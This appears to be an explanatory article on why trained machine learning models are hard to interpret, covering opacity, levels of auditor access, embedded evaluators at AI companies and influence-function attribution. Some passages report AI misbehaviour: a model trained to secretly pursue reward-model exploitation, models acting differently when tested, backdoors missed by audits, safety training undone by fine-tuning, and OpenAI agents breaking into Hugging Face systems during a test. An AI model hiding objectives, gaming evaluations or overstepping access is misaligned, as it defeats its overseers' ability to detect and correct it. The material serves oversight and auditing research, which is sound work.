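# Practical barriers to interpreting trained machine learning models: training data, access and cost

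## What it means to interpret a trained model, and what stands in the way

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose details come from data rather than from a programmer. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, the output is a prediction, and $\theta$ stands for parameters whose values were set by an earlier fitting procedure. In neural networks, the kind of model behind current language and image systems, practitioners call these parameters weights. To interpret a trained model is to work out what it learned and how it arrives at its outputs. This is hard even though anyone with a copy of the weights can read every one of them exactly.

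### From training data to weights

A neural network passes numbers through layers. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, describes the usual arrangement as an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Each unit in a hidden layer (a neuron) multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in repeated small steps. At each step, the training program draws a small batch of examples, runs the network on them and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the desired output is the word or word fragment that comes next in the text. The program calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. When the developer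 stops the process, the training data remain in the model only as their accumulated effect on the weights, and nobody has written down what any particular weight is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes one input. For example, a toy network might have inputs $a$ and $b$, a single hidden neuron $h = \max(0,\, 2a - b)$ and an output $y = 3h + 1$. Training would have fixed the numbers 2, −1, 3 and 1. On the input $a = 3$, $b = 1$, the activation $h$ is 5 and the output is 16. On $a = 1$, $b = 4$, $2a - b$ is negative, so $h$ is 0 and the output is 1. The weights are the same in both runs, but the activation depends on the input. This network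 is also easy to explain. The output stays at 1 until $a$ exceeds half of $b$, then rises as $a$ increases.

A large language model does arithmetic of the same kind, and an engineer could print out all of it, but the printout would run to billions of weights. It would also be hard to interpret because the position of a weight in the file means very little. An engineer can reorder ten neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes, so two files that look unrelated may describe the same function. The network may also use a method that no reader would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as something like angles on a circle, rather than adding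 and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

A published description of a neural network's architecture explains very little about what the network learned. Two networks can have the same form and perform entirely different tasks, differing only in the values of their weights. Gambhir and colleagues point out that Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, is equally readable whatever value its constant takes. This is because the form of the equation carries the meaning. Their argument that learned models differ from classical scientific ones only in size is a useful corrective to talk of mysterious machines, but it overlooks this difference in where the learned content is found.

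Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for explaining a model. For them, understanding means being able to use knowledge of the mechanism to predict the model's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

### Four questions an analyst may ask

Explaining a model can mean at least four things. An analyst may want to know why the model gave a particular output, what a particular internal part does, which training data caused a particular behaviour, or how the model will act on new inputs.

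A medical case shows how questions about a model can differ. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia and assigned less risk to patients who also had asthma. A given patient's low score can be explained by the asthma listed in the record, and the part of the model that handles asthma can be explained as lowering the predicted risk. Neither explanation shows that the pattern came from past patients with asthma, who died less often because they had received more aggressive treatment. Finding that out requires the hospital's data and some knowledge of how the hospital worked. Doctors most need to know what would happen if a hospital relied on the model to decide whom to treat first. Patients with asthma would then lose the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

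A common tool for explaining a single output of a neural network is the saliency map, which marks the parts of the input whose change would most affect that output. Lipton warns that the map is only a local explanation, and that moving one pixel may produce a very different map.

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a model's internal parts. In reverse engineering, the analyst breaks the network into components, proposes a function for each and tests the proposal. In concept-based work, the analyst starts with a concept and looks for components that correspond to it.

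Tracing a behaviour to its causes in the data requires training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to that behaviour. These estimates are fragile because two copies of a network with identical starting weights will respond to different examples if they are trained on the same data in a different order.

Predicting how a model will behave on new inputs is the hardest part. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model can score well on a test set of similar photographs and then fail on a fish in the water.

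### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Early work looked for features in single neurons, but researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Much current work therefore looks for features as directions. If a layer has $n$ neurons, its activations on one input form a list of $n$ numbers, $\mathbf{a}$, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space. A direction $\mathbf{d}$ assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, and the sum $\sum_i a_i d_i$ measures how strongly the input activates that mixture of neurons. The evidence for such features is good in many cases, but not all.

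A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. In the modular addition network, the parts that turn the two numbers into angles, combine the angles and read off the result would make up a circuit. A claim about a circuit is causal, so the analyst tests it by altering or disabling those parts and checking that the output changes as predicted. The analyst also checks that changing other parts does not affect the computation.

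A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that searches for features without being told what to look for. It takes the activations $\mathbf{a}$ of the model under study and rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list of directions, its dictionary:

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j s_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, the $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the dictionary's directions, and the strengths $s_j$ are zero for nearly all entries on any one input. A common training objective is to minimise $\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j s_j$, where $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the reconstruction, the $s_j$ are never negative, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using more entries. Increasing $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The entries have no labels, so someone has to look at the inputs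 on which an entry is active and propose what it stands for.

### Accounts of opacity

Philosophers and computer scientists debated why such systems are opaque well before sparse autoencoders came into use. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article is the usual starting point. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016) describes her three forms of opacity and possible remedies. First, owners may conceal a system to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it; a change in the law, or auditors with a right to inspect, could undo that. Second, people may lack the training to read code; education or specialist intermediaries could help. Third, the system may work at a scale, and by a logic, that does not match human reasoning; the only remedy offered is to build it differently. *The Tyranny of Data* (2016) is more specific, proposing models that people can interpret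 easily, even though they may be less accurate.

Secrecy is a barrier of access, and often of data as well, since owners usually conceal the training set too. Technical illiteracy is a shortage of skilled labour, and so a matter of cost. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) sensibly extends this category: even a fully competent person may fail, because the number of weights and connections makes it infeasible to go through the whole system. Burrell's category of scale is harder to place. Part of it is a problem of quantity, which more labour and computing could reduce, and part is a mismatch in ways of reasoning, which may remain however much of either is added. Her remedy also doesn't help an analyst who has to interpret an existing model.

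Lipton finds that the word "transparency" covers several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep learning offers no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these terms to sort its candidate models, and limits the depth of its decision trees (nested if-then rules) to keep them simulatable.

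Simulatability captures the cost barrier almost by definition. Lipton accepts that, by this standard, a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability is partly a data barrier, because it fails when the analyst does not know what the inputs stand for. Even known inputs can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives indicators of old age or weak immunity. The lack of a guarantee about training is not a practical barrier in this sense, because publishing the data and code would not supply a proof.

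A more recent distinction from the philosophy of science, between inference opacity and training opacity, fits the analyst's situation better. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. One can find the source of each kind of opacity by adding one suspect property to a model that everyone considers transparent and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

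Size can make a model inference-opaque. A naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies simple probabilities estimated from counts, is easy to understand with ten probabilities and impossible for anyone to understand with a billion. Yet it stays training-transparent at any size, because anyone with the data could recompute each probability. A tiny neural network can be training-opaque even if it has only two weights and both are easy to inspect, because each weight results from thousands of small updates whose order may not have been recorded. Inference-opacity is therefore mostly a problem of cost, and training-opacity one of data and records. This argument does not prove that size is the only source of inference-opacity, though examples of small models that resist inspection are hard to find.

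### Data, access and cost

Three practical barriers follow from these accounts. A data barrier exists when the analyst lacks the examples that an explanation depends on. If a model with public weights keeps repeating a false claim about a drug, an analyst without the training text cannot establish whether the claim came from one much-copied web page or from thousands of independent ones. Publishing the data may not remove the barrier. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, also list three other obstacles: data too large and varied to check; training in an open environment such as the web, where nobody can reconstruct afterwards which data influenced the model; and raw data that preprocessing has irreversibly made unreadable.

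An access barrier exists when an analyst cannot reach the part of a system that a method needs. Black-box access lets an analyst only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them read and change weights and activations. The sentencing tool COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a clear example of an access barrier because it is a fairly simple statistical model that its owner keeps as a trade secret. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the tool's method and instead required written warnings and limited its use, although any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if given access.

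A cost barrier exists when everything needed to interpret a model is available, but examining it would take more computing or labour than anyone will pay for. At one minute per entry, a person would need about eight working years to read through a dictionary of a million features. Crooked Timber (2026) suggests treating opacity in general as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the cost of surveying the process behind it.

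That explanation is incomplete, as the same essay acknowledges. A practical barrier is an obstacle that enough data, access, compute or labour would remove. The secrecy of COMPAS is one, since disclosure would open the system to review. A limit in principle remains even with complete data, full access and any realistic budget. For example, a classifier's verdict on a long film review might depend on thousands of words, each contributing a little, with no smaller set that determines the result. An explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would omit most of those words, and one that included them all would be too long to hold in mind.

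Müller similarly distinguishes three grades of opacity. Opacity is shallow when the institution could explain a decision but does not, standard when the experts do not know the explanation either, and deep when they could not know it even with the best efforts. Shallow opacity is an access barrier. Standard and deep opacity are harder to tell apart than their labels suggest, because he describes standard opacity as already concerning what experts can know after research. For a particular model, it is often unclear which of the two an obstacle belongs to, and people have mistaken expensive problems for impossible ones and vice versa.

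In practice, the barriers determine the order of work. An analyst first establishes what access there is, because that determines which methods are available. If the training data are available, the analyst next traces the behaviour back to them, then uses whatever the developer kept from training, such as checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). To study the finished model, the analyst first chooses which inputs to examine it on, because activations exist only for inputs that someone has run. The analyst then collects activations from those inputs, trains a dictionary of features, explains individual outputs, and describes large numbers of neurons and features in words. The resulting account needs to be checked against cases with a known answer, such as a model organism (a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour). These checks should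 come before asking which of the remaining gaps more data, access or money would close, and why gaps persist even in small models whose weights, data and code are all public.

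## Establishing what access the analyst has

Most interpretation methods need white-box access, which a model's developer has and its customers usually lack. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of access among the reasons the field has had little practical effect, since the powerful models that cause the most concern often have private weights.

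### Five levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into black-box, grey-box (some internal information) and white-box, with a separate category for information about how a developer built and deployed the model. Choosing a method requires slightly finer divisions.

An analyst who can see only a model's outputs can run test sets, try questions by hand and compare inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same loan application under two names. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, argues that every auditor should have at least this access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system under review, auditors can collect them before the system has harmed anyone, and the same test works on any kind of model.

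The next level of access adds token probabilities. A token is a word or word fragment, and a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before the software picks one. Suppose a model gives a particular short reply once in 10,000 attempts. An analyst who sees only the replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the probability of never seeing it, $(1 - 0.0001)^n$, falls to 0.05 at $n \approx 30{,}000$. If the interface returns token probabilities for a reply that the analyst supplies, the analyst can find the reply's probability with a single query by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The analyst still has to think of the reply, and many commercial interfaces return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens.

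An analyst with access to a model's weights and activations can calculate gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input value or activation changed slightly. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 input values. Estimating the gradient from outputs alone, by slightly changing one value at a time, takes 150,529 queries. With the weights, the analyst can calculate the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The analyst can also train probes (small classifiers meant to predict a property of the input from the activations), fit a sparse autoencoder, or disable part of a suspected circuit.

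An analyst with permission to fine-tune a model can continue its training on new examples. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but the underlying ability often survives, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples brought it back. If so little training restores an ability, the model probably had it already. Analysts don't always need the previous level of access to get this one. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface without giving them its weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also fine-tune it if they have the hardware and the licence allows it.

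An analyst who has all of a model's weights may still lack its training data, code, checkpoints or documentation. Someone with the data but not the weights can search the text for a false claim but cannot calculate how the claim affected the model.

| Access | Methods it adds | What the analyst still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test sets; comparing outputs after changing one detail of the input; asking the model to explain itself | Any view of the computation |
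| Token probabilities | Measuring small shifts in how likely an output is; using those shifts to search for revealing inputs | Any view of the computation |
| Weights and activations | Gradient-based saliency maps; probes; sparse autoencoders; altering activations to test a circuit | Where the learned content came from |
| Permission to fine-tune | Looking for abilities that the model does not normally display | Where the learned content came from |
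| Training data, code, checkpoints and documentation | Searching the data; comparing stages of training; reviewing the developer's choices; training data attribution, if the weights are available too | Any view of the computation, unless the weights are available too |

Besides the level of access, a usable record includes the model version, the dates of the tests, any known filters, what the interface returned and what the terms of use forbade. The version and dates matter because the developer may replace the model without changing the product name. Filters matter because a commercial service may place them before and after the model, so an analyst who gets a refusal may not know which component produced it. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditors had.

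### What an audit of outputs can miss

They argue against relying on outputs because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and tends to miss unusual failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A finite set of queries can prove that a failure exists, but proving that one is absent requires further assumptions about the model.

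Outputs can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reach its decisions by biased reasoning. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answer is of limited help because the explanation often does not match the computation that produced the answer. When an audit of outputs finds a fault, the main remedy it offers is further training on the examples that failed, which may not fix the cause.

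Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tailor its answers to a user's opinions, to illustrate what access to activations adds. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations and look for a difference. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, and so can't be adjusting to them.

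A simple classifier may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so its failure does not establish that the information is absent. Even if the classifier succeeds, the model can represent a user's politics without using them in its answer. The paper concedes that such methods are imperfect, but the test still provides evidence on a question that sampled conversations cannot address directly.

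*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives more weight to the fact that outputs are, by construction, faithful to how the system behaves when someone queries it, which an interpretation of activations is not guaranteed to be. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both treat black-box access as useful and discuss when an audit needs more. An auditor may need only outputs to find out whether a lender's model treats two groups differently on last year's applications, but needs more to find out why, or whether the difference would persist in a new population.

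Access to a similar model can sometimes substitute for access to the one in question. Casper and colleagues report that people developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack an open model, then trying the same attack on the closed one. Transferring an explanation of one model's circuit is riskier, because a second model may compute the same output in a different way.

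### A direct test with a planted objective

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* surveys what different methods can do, but it does not test groups with different access on the same problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using a model organism built at the AI company Anthropic.

The planted objective concerned reward models, which score answers roughly as human raters would. Developers use these scores to train language models. The experimenters first trained a language model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward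 models score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the experimenters had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and they found the objective using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the objective.

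The result is consistent with the argument for access, but four teams are too few to establish much. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail for some other reason, such as less experience or worse luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with restricted access. The successful teams also all had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which was necessary. Finally, the data contained documents that described the supposed mistakes in plain English, which a team could find by searching for the right phrase. This would rarely be possible with an objective that a model had acquired by accident.

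The experiment shows that people with full access can find a planted objective without knowing beforehand what it is. A fairer measure of the value of each level of access would need many more teams, with some given only the weights and others only the data.

### Reasons for withholding access, and partial arrangements

Developers have several reasons for refusing access, including security and trade secrecy. Nobody can recall weights after publication, and a hostile user could undo a model's safety training with the same brief fine-tuning that an analyst uses to study it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both reasons and gives computing and training information as examples of what is commercially sensitive.

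Privacy concerns apply mostly to the data. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI says the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models includes information that users provide, so an outsider who received the full training set might receive private conversations. Copyright also makes developers cautious, because handing over a dataset can mean copying other people's works, and a precise list of sources could help an author who is suing. Casper and colleagues point out, however, that an auditor may need the data to assess whether the developer used it lawfully.

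The paper also suggests a motive for limiting access that developers are less likely to disclose. A thorough audit may uncover poor performance, security holes or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or expose it to legal claims. Safeguards against leaks do not remove this motive, so the paper expects developers to keep access narrow unless the law requires otherwise.

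The concern about leaks is easier to address, because an analyst can study weights without getting a copy of them. In remote execution, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and runs calculations that the analyst submits. In the most permissive version, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the analyst can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The US National Deep Inference Fabric already offers researchers something similar for large open-weight models. There, remote execution removes a cost barrier, because anyone may download the weights but few can afford to run the models.

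Such a service is hard to design for a secret model because apparently harmless results can reveal the weights. In the toy network described earlier, one weight was 2. If the service reported that an input of 3 contributed 6 to the hidden neuron, the analyst could recover that weight by dividing 6 by 3. Real networks are larger, but the same arithmetic applies. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets a developer object to a particular request and a third party rule on the objection.

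Another proposal gives the analyst unrestricted access to a mock model and mock data. The analyst writes and debugs tests on these, then sends the finished code to the developer, who runs it on the real system. This suits tests that can be specified in advance, but works less well for exploratory interpretation because the next experiment usually depends on the result of the last one.

Developers can also give the analyst access to the model in a secure room on their own premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors, and to financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules bind people who see a company's private accounts. They argue that auditors under similar rules need not pose a greater risk of leaks than the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly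 try to hire.

### Open-weight models, fully open models and disclosure

An analyst who can choose which model to study can avoid most of these negotiations by picking one with public weights. In late 2026, many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models) and Zhipu (the GLM models). These models still trail the best closed ones, so a method that works on them may not work on the most capable models. Their developers also don't release the training data, which an analyst might want as well as the weights.

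Fully open models are rarer and weaker than models released only as weights. The main examples are the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, the older and smaller Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. Researchers who want to connect a model's behaviour to its data, or to watch a feature form during training, mostly have to study models like these and then argue that the findings apply to larger ones.

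Public weights do not guarantee a good description of the model. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 but no technical report on it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The article accompanies *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual index that scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

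The two averages behind that fall are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new indicators, including some on how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The finding about training data doesn't depend on that comparison. Data was among the most opaque areas in 2025, and the project's own site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also records low scores for it in 2023 and 2024.

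OpenAI's entry shows what the index counts as non-disclosure. Asked how it acquires data, the company cited its statement that it trained o3 and o4-mini on public internet material and on material from partners, users, trainers and researchers. This answer scored zero on the index. The statement would fit almost any commercial language model, and an analyst could not use it to check whether a particular document was in the training set.

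The EU's AI Act requires a company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including an open-weight model, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The template covers the types of data, their size in broad bands, the main public datasets and, for text that the developer collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

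The summary leaves out most of what an analyst would need to interpret the model. It names domains rather than pages, and the developer does not have to list individual documents, the number of copies of each or their order in training. In the earlier example of a model that repeats a false claim about a drug, the summary might show that the developer collected text from a large health website, but not whether the claim was on any of the collected pages or how often it appeared. The template is more useful to copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used their sites, than to analysts.

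### Evaluators inside the companies

As of January 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box, according to Casper and colleagues. That changed in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September to letting outside evaluators work on its premises, and Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

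Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains the limits of the earlier arrangement, in which outsiders usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. A company may use a model internally for months before that, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot see from the model's outputs. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

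Anthropic acted first, naming Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as a partner on 18 September. It acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October it gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. Removing architectural details could matter for interpretation, because an explanation of how a circuit works may depend on them.

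UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators at Anthropic, with METR alone in the highest. Organisations in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's version followed on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. However, OpenAI gives each assessor only what it judges necessary for that assessor's task, and the individual agreements are much narrower than the list.

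Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most explicit terms of access. Its staff have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before its answer), selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so that readers can judge how much the restrictions affected its conclusions.

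Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. They may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Under the terms reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it falls short of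 Altman's promise.

A promise of employee-like access can leave unclear whether an evaluator can study weights and activations at all, which is the more basic question for interpretation in the narrower sense. Of OpenAI's four agreements, only Goodfire's centres on the model's internals. Goodfire's researchers will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training, reporting mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though the company also plans to publish findings. METR's agreement lets it draw outputs from checkpoints and read training and monitoring records, and Transluce's lets it read what models write. These forms of access are valuable additions to black-box access, but they fall mostly in the bottom row of the table above, not the middle row.

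Time on site also limits the work. Before the November agreements, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they had six days there in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

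## Tracing a behaviour back to training data

An analyst who has both the weights and the training data can ask which examples are responsible for something the model does. For the model that repeats a false claim about a drug, a search of the training text might find 400 pages that mention the drug. Only some of those pages may have led the model to repeat the claim, and training data attribution is an attempt to identify which ones.

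### What would have happened without an example

The usual definition of an example's effect is counterfactual. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that training produced, and let $f(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the false claim. The effect of a training example $z$ is

$$f(\hat\theta) - f(\hat\theta_{-z}),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the weights that the same procedure would have produced without $z$. If the log-probability is −2 with a certain page in the training set and −5 without it, the page made the claim about 20 times more likely ($e^3 \approx 20$).

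Leave-one-out retraining directly measures how each training example affects a model's behaviour by retraining the model without that example. This takes one run per example, so a dataset of 55,000 images needs 55,000 runs. For a large language model, even one extra run is usually too expensive.

Leaving out one example at a time can also miss the cause. If a thousand pages carry the same claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page scores close to zero even though together they taught the model the claim. The analyst would have to remove groups of pages, and $n$ examples form $2^n$ possible groups. The datamodels method samples these groups by training many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's behaviour based on which examples were in its subset. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat datamodels as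 a kind of oracle that methods needing less computation should try to match, but note that an accurate fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, replace retraining with a calculation on the finished model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

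The derivation starts from the average loss over the training set, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. If training has reached the minimum, the gradient of $J$ at $\hat\theta$ is zero. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The minimum moves by some amount $\Delta$, and at the new minimum the gradients must again balance:

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0.$$

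For a small $\Delta$, the left-hand term is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which records how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Ignoring terms smaller than $\varepsilon$, the equation becomes $H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$, so

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting change in the weights by the gradient of $f$ gives the change in the behaviour:

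$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The gradient of the loss on $z$ measures how strongly that example was influencing the weights. The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the other examples constrain the weights. Where that constraint is weak, removing one example changes the weights a lot.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), that training reached that point, and that removing the example is a small change. The last assumption can fail even in a model with one parameter. Take the line $y = \theta x$, fitted by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The fit is

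$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 18}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.643.$$

With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(y - \theta x)^2$, the gradient at (3, 6) is $-3(6 - 3 \times 1.643) \approx -3.214$, and the Hessian of the average loss is $14/3$. The estimated change from removing the point is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{3}{14} \times (-3.214) \approx -0.230$, which puts $\theta$ at about 1.413. Refitting the line to (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives $\theta = 1.000$.

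The error comes from the 14 in the Hessian, which includes 9 from the point being removed. Removing that point leaves 5, and $3.214 / 5 \approx 0.643$ is the true change. Statisticians call a point's share of this total its leverage. The leverage of (3, 6) is 9/14, so the influence estimate captures only the remaining 5/14 of the true change. The loss here is quadratic and the fit reaches its exact minimum, so the error isn't caused by the difficulties of neural networks.

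| Points removed | Leverage | Influence estimate of θ | θ after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | 1.689 | 1.692 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | 1.827 | 1.900 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | 1.413 | 1.000 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 6) | 13/14 | 1.597 | 1.000 |

Dividing the estimated change by one minus the leverage corrects the error exactly for a single point in this model. The last row shows a group of two points, (2, 2) and (3, 6). Their separate estimates largely cancel when added, which suggests that removing both points would hardly matter. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, found that including second-order terms improved the estimates for groups in linear models.

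In an ordinary linear fit, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so they are small on average when there are many more examples than parameters. A large neural network may have more weights than training examples, in which case we can't use this argument to conclude that the leverages are small.

### What the estimate means in a neural network

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by using a known method to multiply the Hessian by a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeating that step until the result converged.

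"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared its estimates of how removing a training example would change a model's loss with the results of retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters that classified handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples. That is a good result, but the network was retrained from its finished weights rather than from scratch, which is an easier test.

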